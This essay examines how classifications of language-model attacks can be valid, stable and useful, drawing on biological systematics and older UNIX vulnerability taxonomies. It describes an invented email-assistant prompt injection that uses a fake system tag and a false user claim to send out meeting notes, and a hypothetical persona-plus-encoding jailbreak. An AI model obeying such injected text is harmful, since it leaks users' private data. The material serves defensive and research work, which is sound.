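# What makes a classification of language model attacks valid, stable and useful

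## LLM attacks and what it means to classify them

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots, coding agents and email assistants run on such models. An attack on an LLM is an input, usually in ordinary language, that makes the model do something its developer or user did not want, such as explaining how to make a poison or forwarding somebody's private mail. Since 2022, researchers, companies and standards bodies have published dozens of schemes that sort these attacks into kinds, but the schemes differ in what they sort by. Before LLMs existed, biologists were already arguing over how to build and judge such schemes for species, and computer security researchers for software flaws.

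### Why the attacks work

An LLM takes in text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters. A typical application assembles the model's input from several pieces. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that proposes a taxonomy called PIAtlas, represents the input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is data such as retrieved documents, web pages and the output of other programs. The developer intends the model to obey s and u and to treat d only as material to work on.

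However, the model receives all three as "a single continuous stream of tokens" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Role tags divide the stream into stretches labelled system, user, tool and so on, and some labels carry more authority than others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" that gives each instruction an authority level according to its source. Damianakis and Psounis compiled a ranking from several vendors' documents, with the system prompt near the top, the user's message in the middle, and web pages, retrieved files and tool outputs at the bottom with no authority.

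Training teaches the model to respect this ranking, but nothing outside the model enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as the name box on a web form. Developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. An LLM has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate, the line reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's own instruction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly judges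 delimiters and role labels to be useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

Ye and colleagues measured how weak the labels can be. They trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal states, which role the model assigns to each token. Then they wrapped a whole conversation, including passages of the model's own reasoning, in user tags. The classifiers still gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and 2% of being user text. This test used one short conversation about gardening and one open model, but the researchers found a similar pattern in several models when they put user-style text inside tool tags.

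Most of what follows uses one invented example, the email attack. A user asks an email assistant to summarise an attached document. The document contains an instruction that the user cannot see. The attacker has wrapped it in a fake system tag and written it as if it came from the user. The instruction is to send the user's meeting notes to an outside address before writing the summary. Damianakis and Psounis reproduce a very similar template from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for LLM agents. In that template, a tag presents the text as a notice to the model, the message carries the user's name, and the request is presented as a step to complete before the user's own task.

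### Attack, weakness, hazard

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce content that its safety training is meant to prevent. Prompt injection is attacker text that overrides the instructions of an application or its user. The injection is direct if the attacker puts the text in a message to the model, and indirect if the attacker puts it in data the model reads. The email attack is an indirect injection but not a jailbreak, because sending meeting notes is an ordinary task for an assistant.

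Other papers draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injections differently. Damianakis and Psounis treat them as overlapping sets. They count making a support bot recommend a competitor as only an injection, because it breaks only the application's rules. Getting forbidden content out of a bare model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, written for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, define jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user that aims to get round restrictions on the model's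 output. The overlapping definition seems better, if only because the MLCommons definition counts a jailbreak of a bare model as an injection, even though there is nothing to inject into.

These choices affect what a scheme covers. PIAtlas leaves out benchmarks devoted to jailbreaks, and the MLCommons taxonomy leaves out injections that arrive through documents, so comparing their coverage partly means comparing different subjects. The definition of injection is also unsettled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists its adequacy among the open research questions, and notes that developers typically cannot provably enforce the popular reading, on which a model should follow no instruction found in data. That reading also conflicts with some ordinary uses, such as when a user asks an assistant to work through the to-do list in a document.

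An attack is also distinct from the flaw it exploits. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness. Its *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and an attack pattern as the common approach to exploiting a weakness. Usage varies even among official bodies. The *weakness* entry in NIST's online glossary collects several definitions, including "poor coding practices" and a type of bug that someone can exploit. Here, a weakness is a flaw in a system that an attack can exploit. In the email attack, the main weakness is the missing boundary between instructions and data, and a second is that the assistant is allowed to send mail without asking anyone.

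Maple and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, identified by the kind of content or outcome, and risk as the likelihood of that outcome combined with its severity. In the email attack, the hazard is a loss of privacy. They keep hazards and attacks on separate scales because an attacker can use one technique to create many hazards, or use many techniques to create the same hazard.

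The last distinction is how the attacker found the text. Some people write attacks by hand, some have another model rewrite failed attempts, and some run an optimisation algorithm that searches for a string that works. Any of these methods could in principle produce the same text. A list with the entries "privacy leak", "role-play" and "machine-optimised" therefore mixes a hazard, a technique and a search method, and a single attack can belong under all three headings.

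### The forms and bases of a classification

The simplest classification is a flat list of categories. A tree arranges categories under broader ones, as CWE does when it runs from very abstract "pillar" weaknesses down to variants tied to a particular language or technology. A faceted scheme, or grid, describes each attack by several independent properties at once. Vassilev and colleagues name five such properties: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Grids grow quickly, since just two kinds of delivery, four goals and six techniques make 48 cells, many of which may stay empty.

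A scheme can also look like a tree even though its branches overlap. The index to the NIST taxonomy groups attacks on generative AI by the property they violate, and it lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, with the same identifier each time. This is sensible for looking up attacks, but adding up the branches does not give the total number of attacks, because prompt injection would be counted four times.

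Designers of a classification must also choose whether an attack can have more than one label. Maple and colleagues require each prompt to fall in exactly one lowest-level category, or leaf. They defer prompts with no clearly dominant technique to later versions. PIAtlas instead labels stretches of text, so one attack can have several labels. Under its rules, the fake tag in the email attack is "structural spoofing", the claim to be the user is "social engineering", and the added step is "instruction manipulation".

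Single labels keep the statistics simple, because each category has one success rate and the shares sum to 100%. They are hard to apply to composite attacks, which combine techniques from several categories. When Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks, only 38% fell in a single class. This is partly due to their coding rules. Nearly every injection contains a command and so counts as instruction manipulation, which means that any additional technique makes it a composite. Even so, a single-label scheme needs a rule for deciding which part of the email attack matters most, because the text alone is not enough to decide.

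Every scheme needs a basis of division, the property it uses to separate its categories. One candidate is surface features, the properties visible in the attack text, such as an encoding, a persona or a tag. Another is mechanism, the way an attack changes the model's behaviour, as the scheme's authors understand it. The email attack, for instance, might work by causing the model to misidentify the speaker. A third is lineage, the descent of an attack from earlier attacks by copying and modification. A scheme based on lineage would group the email attack with the template its author adapted, however different the two now look. Many published schemes use goal (here, data theft) or delivery (here, a document that the assistant reads).

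Surface and mechanism are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Damianakis and Psounis name their classes after mechanisms but ask annotators to assign them from the text alone. The annotators therefore record features of the wording, and the link between wording and mechanism is a theory that needs separate evidence.

### Four tests

Validity is how well the categories match real differences between attacks. Stability is how well categories and past labels keep their meaning when somebody revises the scheme. Maple and colleagues want new kinds of attack to be added as new leaves, with no change to the labels of attacks already classified. Inter-coder reliability is how consistently independent people using the same definitions give an attack the same label. Researchers usually report it with a statistic such as kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Predictive use is what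 one can infer from a label about unseen cases, such as which defence will work.

A scheme can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose an email assistant faces twenty attacks, and training the model to distrust claims about who is speaking stops ten of them.

Suppose first that the scheme sorts attacks by whether the text contains an angle bracket. Two coders agree on all twenty attacks, and they would agree again in ten years. The defence stops five of the ten attacks with a bracket and five of the ten without. So the scheme is reliable and stable, but it doesn't help predict which attacks the defence will stop. It also has poor validity, because an attacker who retypes the fake tag with square brackets moves the email attack into the other category while changing almost nothing about it.

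The coders then sort the same twenty attacks by whether each works by making the model mistake who is speaking. They agree on thirteen, labelling seven "mistaken speaker" and six "other". The defence stops six of the seven "mistaken speaker" attacks, one of the six "other" attacks, and three of the seven on which the coders disagree. When the coders agree on a label, it predicts rather well whether the defence will work, but they disagree on about a third of the attacks. A year later, a revision of the scheme splits "mistaken speaker" into "false system" and "false user". The email attack contains both a fake system tag and a claim to be the user. Its old label matches neither new category, so somebody has to reread the attack, and last year's counts are no longer comparable with this year's.

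Agreement is the easiest of the four to obtain, because an author can always define categories by obvious features. High agreement alone is therefore weak evidence that a scheme is good.

### Who relies on the labels

Benchmark builders use categories to decide which attacks to include and how to report results. They need categories that different teams apply in the same way and that keep their meaning between releases. Otherwise, as Maple and colleagues point out, a model can seem to have become more robust when only the mix of attacks has changed.

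Defenders want a label that points to a countermeasure. PIAtlas assigns a type of defence to each class, such as decoding text before inspecting it when the attack relies on obfuscation. David C puts more weight on limiting what the system can do, so that a model which reads email from strangers has no access to privileged tools. A defender who follows that advice needs to know how the attack text reached the model and what permissions the assistant had, and has little use for fine distinctions between attack wordings.

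People who report incidents often have less to work from, and may know what the assistant did and where the text came from without ever seeing the text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) covers the August 2026 risk list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. The list ranks prompt injection first even though relatively few incidents have been recorded. With so few records, it matters more when a reporter cannot fill in a category. Damianakis and Psounis mapped thirteen publicly disclosed incidents to their classes and found that in many of them the decisive trick was the delivery, which PIAtlas deliberately leaves out.

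Auditors have to judge whether someone else's testing was adequate, so they need a stated scope, a reason for each inclusion and omission, and rules they can apply themselves to check the labels. People who keep risk registers also want categories of harm. Maple and colleagues accept that these categories are useful for governance but find them too coarse for sorting individual prompts.

One catalogue can serve several of these groups if its entries can be arranged in more than one way. MITRE publishes CWE in different "views": one organised around concepts software developers meet in their work, one for hardware designers, and one for researchers that groups weaknesses by behaviour. A catalogue of LLM attacks could do the same if contributors record each attack's delivery, goal and technique separately when they file it.

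## Arguments from biology for grouping by resemblance, cause or descent

Biologists have argued about the right basis for classification for much longer than AI researchers have. From the mid-1960s to the 1980s, systematists, who study biological classification, disagreed so bitterly over whether to group organisms by resemblance or by descent that historians call the period the Systematist Wars. The rival schools differed in their theoretical commitments, their units, and their criteria for ordering those units. The philosopher David Hull, who wrote one of the main histories of the dispute, later named these as the basic elements of any classification, in a passage quoted in the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) article on species.

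The biological arguments about resemblance and descent apply fairly directly to LLM attacks, because surface features are a form of resemblance and lineage is a form of descent. Mechanism has a looser counterpart in the work of philosophers who asked what makes a category useful for prediction. None of these people wrote about LLM attacks, so every application to attacks below is an inference from their arguments.

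### Three schools of systematics

When the dispute began, most systematists practised evolutionary taxonomy, whose best-known proponents were the zoologists Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson. They wanted a classification to reflect both the order in which lineages had branched and how much each had changed since. According to *How Phenograms and Cladograms Became Molecular Phylogenetic Trees* (Kranke, 2024), they gave some characters more weight than others and relied on existing ideas about a group's evolution. A character is any feature that varies between organisms, such as the number of toes. *Well-Structured Biology* (Sterner, 2014) summarises Simpson's account of the work in eight steps, from selecting specimens, through inferring an evolutionary pattern, to ranking and naming the groups. Simpson added that taxonomists do this with "overlapping, jumping, and backtracking", so much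 depended on the expert's judgement.

Phenetics began with outsiders who needed the experts' classifications but did not trust how the experts made them. Peter Sneath, a medical microbiologist, wanted to know how many species were in *Chromobacterium*, a poorly known genus of bacteria. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Sneath (1986) recalls that he read up on taxonomic theory and found "very little logic" in it. At the University of Kansas, the statistician Robert Sokal bet colleagues that mathematics could classify organisms better than their traditional methods. Sterner reports that the bee specialist Charles Michener, one of those colleagues, gave Sokal data on 122 characters of 98 bee species. Sokal's classification slightly improved on Michener's own, and Michener accepted it.

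In *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963), Sokal and Sneath turned these experiments into a general method. A researcher records many characters for each unit, codes them in a table, and computes an overall similarity for each pair of units. An algorithm then joins the most similar units into clusters, and the clusters into larger ones. The researcher may use any character that doesn't follow logically from another, and gives them all equal weight. Sneath's reason for equal weights was that a character seems important only because it is correlated with many others. If so, a researcher who counts them all will pick up the correlations without deciding in advance which characters matter.

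The method produces a tree diagram called a phenogram, which shows degrees of similarity, not ancestry. Kranke's example is Gary Schnell's 1970 phenogram of gulls, based on 51 skeletal measurements. Sokal and Sneath accepted evolution, but according to *Categorizing Ideas about Trees*, they thought in 1963 that nobody could find the phylogeny of species, meaning the actual pattern of descent. Their second book, ten years later, covered numerical methods for reconstructing phylogenies, but as a task separate from classifying.

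Cladistics goes back to the entomologist Willi Hennig, whose 1950 book appeared in English in 1966. Hennig accepted only monophyletic groups, or clades, each made up of one ancestral species and all of its descendants. To find them, cladists look for shared derived characters, which are features that first appeared in the group's own ancestor. Kranke illustrates this with Greg Spicer's 1985 study of nine shrimp species. Two of the species have a rounded appendage at the front, and the other seven have one with two lobes. The rounded form is newer, so it is evidence that those two species are each other's closest relatives. The other seven kept the two-lobed form from an ancestor that all nine share, so it gives no reason to put the seven in a group of their own.

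Cladists cannot observe how the shrimps evolved, so they choose between possible trees by parsimony, preferring the one that requires the fewest changes in traits. The resulting cladogram shows which species are most closely related, but it does not identify their ancestors.

### Homology, analogy and the main objections

A bat's wing and a bird's wing contain corresponding bones because both animals inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor. Biologists call this similarity homology. That ancestor could not fly, and bats and birds evolved flight separately, so as wings the two are only analogous, meaning they are alike because they do the same job. A category of all winged vertebrates would therefore have a clear definition but no single origin.

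Cladists objected that overall similarity mixes analogies, old features that some species have kept, and the derived features that indicate a clade. The pheneticists did not deny this, and Kranke quotes Sneath and Sokal as writing that phenetic similarity "may be an indicator of cladistic relationship" without necessarily matching it. They replied that a classification has a different purpose, so much of the quarrel was about what a classification is for. For Sneath, a natural classification was the one that carried the most information, predicted well and served the most purposes, whereas for cladists it was the one that reflected evolutionary relationships.

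A statistician's objection was more damaging because it applied even if one accepted the pheneticists' aim. Cormack (1971), in *A Review of Classification*, complained that researchers were clustering data "often irrelevantly and unjustifiably", and surveyed many definitions of both similarity and cluster. Two researchers who choose different definitions can get different groups from the same organisms. Sterner explains how Sokal and Sneath partly answered this objection. They treated the recorded characters as a sample from a much larger population of traits, so the classification should become more stable as the sample grows, much as a poll does. This helps researchers choose characters, provided the sample is fair, but it doesn't help them choose a similarity measure.

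The pheneticists in turn accused evolutionary taxonomists of circular reasoning. A taxonomist who uses beliefs about evolution to build a classification cannot then treat the classification as evidence for those beliefs. Sokal and Sneath's procedure avoids this because each stage uses only the output of the stage before. Hennig also moved back and forth between evidence and conclusion, and he defended the practice as "reciprocal illumination". The biologist uses a proposed pattern of descent to interpret the similarities, then checks the pattern against further evidence, such as where the species live. Hennig granted that this looks logically circular but denied that it is a problem in practical research.

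The defence is reasonable when the new evidence could have contradicted the theory, as the geographic distribution of species could. It is weaker when the same observations are used both to form the theory and to confirm it. PIAtlas may have this problem because its annotators infer mechanisms from wording alone, so counting the attacks in each class cannot show that the mechanisms are real.

The best-known objection to evolutionary taxonomy concerns reptiles. Crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards, so a group that contains crocodiles and lizards but not birds omits some of its common ancestor's descendants. Cladists call such a group paraphyletic and reject it. Mayr replied that birds have changed so much since the split that grouping them with crocodiles reveals little about either. Mayr and Bock, in *Classifications and other ordering systems*, include information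 retrieval and inference about unstudied properties among the objectives of an ordering system. A group defined purely by descent can be a poor basis for such inference when one branch has changed fast, though it is still the right group for reconstructing history.

Hull says the cladists won, but Kranke disputes this. Molecular phylogenetics, which infers descent from DNA and protein sequences, arose outside systematics and adopted practices from both camps. Biologists now read both kinds of diagram as evolutionary trees. The phenetic method also kept a practical use. According to *Prokaryotic taxonomy and nomenclature in the age of big sequence data*, numerical taxonomy of bacteria served mainly to identify them and lacked a rigorous evolutionary framework. Biologists also disagree on what "species" means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* notes.

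Biology's move towards classification by descent is a poor argument for classifying attacks the same way. Biologists could make that move partly because DNA gave them a huge record of descent, most of which has no visible effect on the organism. An attack has only its text. The words people copy are also the words that act on the model, so evidence of descent is hard to separate from evidence of shared function.

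### Why some categories support prediction

Philosophers use the term natural kind for a category that matches a real division in the world. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts "water", "dog" and "hurricane" with "round and green things". If we know that an animal is a dog, we can infer a good deal about its diet, lifespan and diseases. The category "round and green things" doesn't let us infer anything else about its members, and the earlier scheme that sorted attacks by whether they contain an angle bracket has the same fault.

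The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes a traditional view that each kind has an essence, a property that all of its members have and nothing else has. This view works for chemical elements, since every atom of gold has 79 protons, but it works badly for species. A tiger may be born without stripes or lose a leg, and evolution can in time alter any feature that tigers now share.

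The philosopher Richard Boyd (1991) defends a looser account, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of a common cause. No single property is necessary. Tigers resemble each other because they interbreed, share ancestors and develop in similar ways, and these processes keep producing animals with most of the usual features. The common cause also justifies prediction, since one can infer from a few of the properties that the cause is probably at work, and then infer the rest. Without a common cause, the properties may occur together in the sample only by chance, and the next case may not fit the pattern.

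Boyd was answering the philosopher Ian Hacking, who questioned whether property clusters and social kinds belong in the theory of natural kinds. If a natural kind needs only a cause that keeps its properties together, then attacks could form natural kinds even though people create them.

A category of attacks could be held together by a shared weakness in models or by copying. If several attacks succeed because a model misidentifies who is speaking, a defence that corrects this error should stop most of them, including ones nobody has written yet. If the attacks come from one template, an investigator can predict what wording the next variant will probably contain and perhaps where it will appear, but can predict the effect of a defence only as long as the copies still work the way the original did. A category based on a shared weakness lasts only until developers repair that weakness, after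 which the attacks share only whatever similarities their text has.

Hull and the biologist Michael Ghiselin made the related argument that a species is an individual, a particular thing with a beginning, an end and a location in history. On this view, a species is more like a family than a kind such as gold. By the same reasoning, "the descendants of this prompt" works like a family name. It helps people trace and refer to attacks, but any other conclusions it supports depend on how faithfully people have copied the prompt.

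### One attack with two possible relatives

Three hypothetical attacks make the same forbidden request. Attack A is a persona prompt, which asks the model in plain text to play a character who has no rules. To make attack B, somebody copied A, encoded it by rewriting the text reversibly in other symbols, and added a plain-text line in front telling the model to decode it. Someone who had never seen A or B made attack C by encoding the request alone and putting a similar line in front. A contains one misspelt word, which B's author copied without noticing.

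A coder decodes B and C, then fills in a character table with 1 for each feature present and 0 for each one absent.

| Character | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives the model a character to play | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Says that the character has no rules | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Contains the misspelt word | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Puts the request in an encoding | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Tells the model to decode it | 0 | 1 | 1 |
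| 6. Asks for the answer in the same encoding | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Shows no readable word about the forbidden topic | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A simple similarity score divides the number of features that two attacks share by the number that at least one of them has. It is named after Taffee Tanimoto, an IBM mathematician who, according to *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, worked with a botanist in 1960 on classifying plants by computer. A and C share no features, so they score 0. A and B share three out of seven, or 0.43. B and C share four out of seven, or 0.57, so grouping by resemblance puts B with C.

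Building a descent tree also requires a starting point, to tell which features are new. Biologists use an outgroup, a species from just outside the group they are studying. Here the outgroup can be the bare request in plain text, which has none of the seven features. If A and B are closest relatives, the first three features need one change each, in the common ancestor of A and B. The other four need two changes each, for example by arising separately in B and in C, for a total of 3 + 8 = 11. If B and C are closest relatives, the first three features need two changes each and the other four need one each, for a total of 6 + 4 = 10. The second tree is therefore more parsimonious, but it is wrong, because B's author copied A.

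The fault lies in the table. Row 7 follows from row 4, because an encoded request cannot show a readable word about its topic. The pheneticists' own rule against logically redundant characters excludes row 7, and without that row both methods give a tie. Rows 4, 5 and 6 are not logically redundant, but they are not really independent either, because somebody who encodes a request has an obvious reason to tell the model to decode it, and perhaps to want the answer encoded too. Rows 1 and 2 also tend to occur together. A coder could instead treat the persona as one character, the encoding as a second and the misspelling as a third.

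| Coding of the table | A–B score | B–C score | Changes if A and B are closest | Changes if B and C are closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven rows | 0.43 | 0.57 | 11 | 10 |
| Without row 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9 | 9 |
| Persona, misspelling, encoding | 0.67 | 0.33 | 4 | 5 |

Both methods now group B with A, but only because of one misspelt word. Without it, they would give a tie again. The misspelling is good evidence of descent because it serves no purpose. Two authors might independently think of encoding a request, since encoding is useful, but they are unlikely to make the same useless mistake. Manuscript scholars have long used shared copying errors in this way to work out which scribe copied from which book. Biologists would call the misspelling in A and B a homology and the encoding in B and C an analogy.

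A pheneticist could fairly object that this judgement comes from outside the table. But the choice of table matters just as much, and can push the result the other way. If the coder had scored the raw text without decoding it, the persona and the misspelling in B would have been invisible. The pair B and C would then have scored 1.0, and the pair A and B zero. A filter that inspects only the raw text would miss the same features.

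Once we know that attack B descends from attack A, B belongs under Hennig's rule in any group that contains A and its descendants. A scheme that files B under "encoding" and leaves A's other descendants under "persona" separates B from its relatives, as older classifications separated birds from reptiles. An evolutionary taxonomist might allow this because the encoding has changed B a great deal.

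Grouping by mechanism gives a third answer, which depends on the model. Suppose one model refuses A but complies with B and C. The encoding is enough to get the request through, so the persona is unnecessary and B belongs with C. A second model complies with A and B but refuses C, which suggests that B relies on the persona and belongs with A. A third model refuses A and C but complies with B. In that case the attack needs both the persona and the encoding, so B belongs with neither A nor C. These tests show which parts of an attack matter, but learning why would require looking inside the model. They also show that a mechanism label is incomplete without the name of a model, whereas B's descent from A is the same whichever model receives it.

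### How far the analogy with biology holds

B had one parent. More realistically, its author might have taken the persona from A and the encoding from a published attack like C. B would then have two parents, and no tree could show its history correctly, because a tree's branches can split but not join.

Biologists have the same difficulty with some organisms. In hybridisation, which is common in plants, two species interbreed and can found a new lineage that descends from both. In horizontal gene transfer, a bacterium acquires genes from another bacterium, which may be only distantly related. The genes often arrive on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that can move between cells, and they have a different history from the rest of the cell. Biologists represent these cases by drawing networks or by building separate trees for separate genes.

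Gene transfer is the closer comparison for most composite attacks, because an attacker can take one trick without the rest. This suggests recording descent for each component, since the persona in B comes from A and the encoding from somewhere else. Defenders may also care more about components than about families. Resistance genes often move between bacteria on plasmids, so a doctor choosing an antibiotic needs to know whether the bacterium carries a resistance gene, whatever its ancestors carried. A defender facing B similarly wants to know whether encodings work against the model.

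Reinvention is a bigger problem, because people who face the same obstacle often think of the same solution. Phenetics is itself an example, since Sterner reports that three groups working independently published its founding papers within thirteen months in 1957 and 1958. Attackers all work against a small number of widely used models, so analogy among attacks should be common. Some cases also have no good counterpart in biology. If C's author had read a description of encoding attacks and then written one from scratch, C would take its idea from that description but none of its text. If lineage is defined as copying and modification, C would still count as a new line, though this seems rather arbitrary.

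A species evolves through small changes to inherited traits, but attackers also design their prompts, and can replace every sentence in an afternoon or have another model paraphrase the text. Paraphrasing removes the useless details, such as misspellings, that are the best evidence of copying. However, an attack's ancestors, unlike fossils, may survive complete, with a date and an author's name, wherever somebody has archived the forum or repository. How much of the real descent of jailbreaks researchers can recover is an empirical question.

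*The treeness of the tree of historical trees of life* applies cladistics to another human product, the tree diagrams that biologists have drawn. It recovers a group of "Pheneticists", including Sokal and Sneath, that earlier authors had already recognised. Ten coded features support the group, which is some evidence that the method can find sensible groups among designed things. But seven of the ten are absences, such as the lack of a time axis or an outgroup, and a single decision to leave out evolution could explain several of them. The encoding rows in the table above have the same defect.

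*Generalising Ward's Method for Use with Manhattan Distances* applies numerical taxonomy to languages. Its authors choose hierarchical clustering because they assume that languages are related, some more closely than others. The clustering can't confirm that assumption, because this type of algorithm returns a hierarchy whatever data it receives. A tree of attacks produced this way would therefore not be evidence that the attacks had descended from one another.

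The distinction between homology and analogy still applies to attacks, because it requires only copying and reinvention, and attacks have both. Cormack's complaint about unexamined measures of similarity also still applies. Hennig's rule that every group must be a complete branch does not, at least for whole attacks, because an attack derived from two earlier ones belongs to two branches at once.

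### How biologists keep names stable

Throughout these arguments, biologists kept using the same names for most organisms by separating the rules for naming from theories about classification. International codes govern the names of animals, plants, algae, fungi and bacteria, but biologists decide for themselves where one species ends and the next begins.

The main device is the type specimen. A biologist who names a new species of animal designates a specimen, usually in a museum, and the name belongs from then on to whatever species contains that specimen. The type need not be typical of the species. If a later biologist splits the species in two, the part that contains the type keeps the old name and the other part gets a different one. If a later biologist merges two species, the merged species contains two types, and under the principle of priority it normally takes the older name. Taxonomists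 list the newer name as a synonym under the accepted one, so that readers can still find what earlier authors wrote.

For example, the palaeontologist Othniel Marsh named *Apatosaurus* in 1877 and *Brontosaurus* in 1879. In 1903 Elmer Riggs concluded that they were one genus, so the older name, *Apatosaurus*, was kept and *Brontosaurus* became a synonym. In 2015 Emanuel Tschopp, Octávio Mateus and Roger Benson compared the skeletons again and argued for two genera. They could reuse the name *Brontosaurus*, and it was clear which bones it covered, because the name had remained attached to Marsh's original skeleton.

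Priority can also cause problems when a forgotten name displaces a familiar one, and the codes allow committees to make exceptions. Bacteriologists had accumulated so many doubtful names that they started again in 1980 from an approved list and dropped most of the rest. Their code also generally requires the type of a new species to be a living culture that other laboratories can obtain and test.

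A catalogue of LLM attacks could copy most of this. Each category would have one archived attack as its type, a record of the model version it was tested on, and a list of the names other schemes use for the category. The living culture is the better precedent, since an attack can be retested only while its model still runs. The catalogue would probably have to restrict access to the archive, because the types would include working attacks.

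A classification of attacks should also avoid putting an attack's group in its name. The first word of a species name is its genus, so *Brontosaurus excelsus* became *Apatosaurus excelsus* when biologists moved the species to another genus. A name like "persona jailbreak, encoded variant" would likewise have to change whenever the attack was reclassified, so a plain serial number is more stable.

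Types do more to keep category names stable than to keep statistics comparable. If the earlier category "mistaken speaker" had had a type, everyone would know which of its two successors keeps the name, but someone would still have to relabel the old attacks one by one.

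## Logical tests of a classification from older security research

A type specimen determines which category keeps a name, but it does not show whether the category is sensible. In the 1990s, computer security researchers checked this without a large dataset by trying to classify a single well-understood flaw. If two careful people could follow a scheme's rules and put the flaw in different categories, the scheme had a logical fault.

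The schemes they tested went back to two American studies of the 1970s. RISOS (Research Into Secure Operating Systems) sorted operating system flaws into seven classes, such as "incomplete parameter validation", in which a program fails to check an input value. Protection Analysis also covered ordinary programs, and had nine classes under four headings: protection, validation, synchronisation and choice of operation. *A Taxonomy of UNIX System and Network Vulnerabilities* (Bishop, 1995) built on Protection Analysis and described each UNIX flaw along several axes. In the same year, Taimur Aslam at Purdue University produced a more detailed scheme for organising a database of UNIX faults. Aslam separated configuration errors, environment faults and coding faults, and supplied a decision procedure for assigning each fault to a class.

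### The xterm log file

Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, required a taxonomy to identify each item uniquely. They took biology to do this with its ranks from kingdom down to genus, although a genus can contain many species. A classifier works through a sequence of decision procedures, and each one fills in one entry of an ordered list, or tuple. A taxonomy is thus a function f that takes a vulnerability v and returns exactly one tuple, f(v) = (c₁, c₂, …, cₙ). Bishop and Bailey wanted uniqueness so that people could count the known flaws in each larger class and decide where to concentrate their efforts.

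One of the two test cases was xterm, a UNIX program that opens a terminal window and can save a log of the session to a file. It runs with the powers of root, the account that may do anything. If the log file already exists, xterm first checks that the user has permission to write to it, and then opens it by name. Between those two steps, an attacker can delete the file and make its name point to the system's password file. xterm then appends the log to the password file, which the attacker can use to create a root account with no password.

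Three programs take part, and Protection Analysis classifies the flaw differently from the viewpoint of each. For xterm, it is improper change (class 1c), because the file behind the name changed between the check and the use. For the attacker's program, it is improper deletion (1e), because the attacker removed something still in use. For the operating system, it is improper indivisibility (3a), because checking and opening should have been a single uninterruptible step.

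In a later note, *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, Bishop repeated the exercise with a flaw that the Internet worm of 1988 had made famous. A UNIX server called fingerd expected a name of at most 512 characters but never checked the length. An attacker could send 536 characters, and the last 24 overwrote the address of the instructions the computer would run next. The table gives the classes for both flaws.

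| Flaw | Scheme | Flawed program's viewpoint | Attacking program's viewpoint | Operating system's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xterm | Protection Analysis | Improper change | Improper deletion | Improper indivisibility |
| xterm | Aslam | Access rights validation error | Incorrect permissions | Inadequate serialisation |
| fingerd | Protection Analysis | Improper validation | Improper operand | Improper isolation of a detail |
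| fingerd | RISOS | Incomplete parameter validation | Violable limit | Inadequate authorisation |
| fingerd | Aslam | Boundary condition error | Boundary condition error | Environment fault |

A flaw's class also depends on how abstractly one describes it. Bishop explains that under RISOS, a flaw like the one in xterm can count as inconsistent parameter validation at the lowest level, because successive system calls do not check that they are dealing with the same object. One level up, it is inadequate serialisation, because the program failed to keep two steps together. Higher still, it is an exploitable logic error, because somebody can delete an object while a program is using it.

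None of these answers is a mistake, so the example shows a fault in the schemes themselves. They were supposed to provide a function f(v), but the class depends on f(v, p, a), where p is the viewpoint and a is the level of abstraction. Two people who choose different values of p can both follow the rules and still disagree. This can happen even when the rules are clear. Aslam's decision procedure rules out some alternatives, but the xterm flaw still has three classes under it. Colleagues in one laboratory probably share a viewpoint, so the fault can stay hidden until they compare their records with someone else's.

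Bishop rejects the idea of recording all three classes as a triple, because the classes overlap so much that it is often unclear what to put in each place. Bishop and Bailey's report ends with ideas for a more precise taxonomy, and Bishop's note develops a different kind of scheme, which describes a flaw by the set of conditions that must all hold for it to exist. The xterm flaw requires both that the program leaves a gap between checking a file and opening it by name, and that an attacker can change which file the name refers to. If either condition fails, so does the attack. The fingerd flaw has four conditions, including that the program doesn't check the input's length and that the computer can execute data as if it were instructions.

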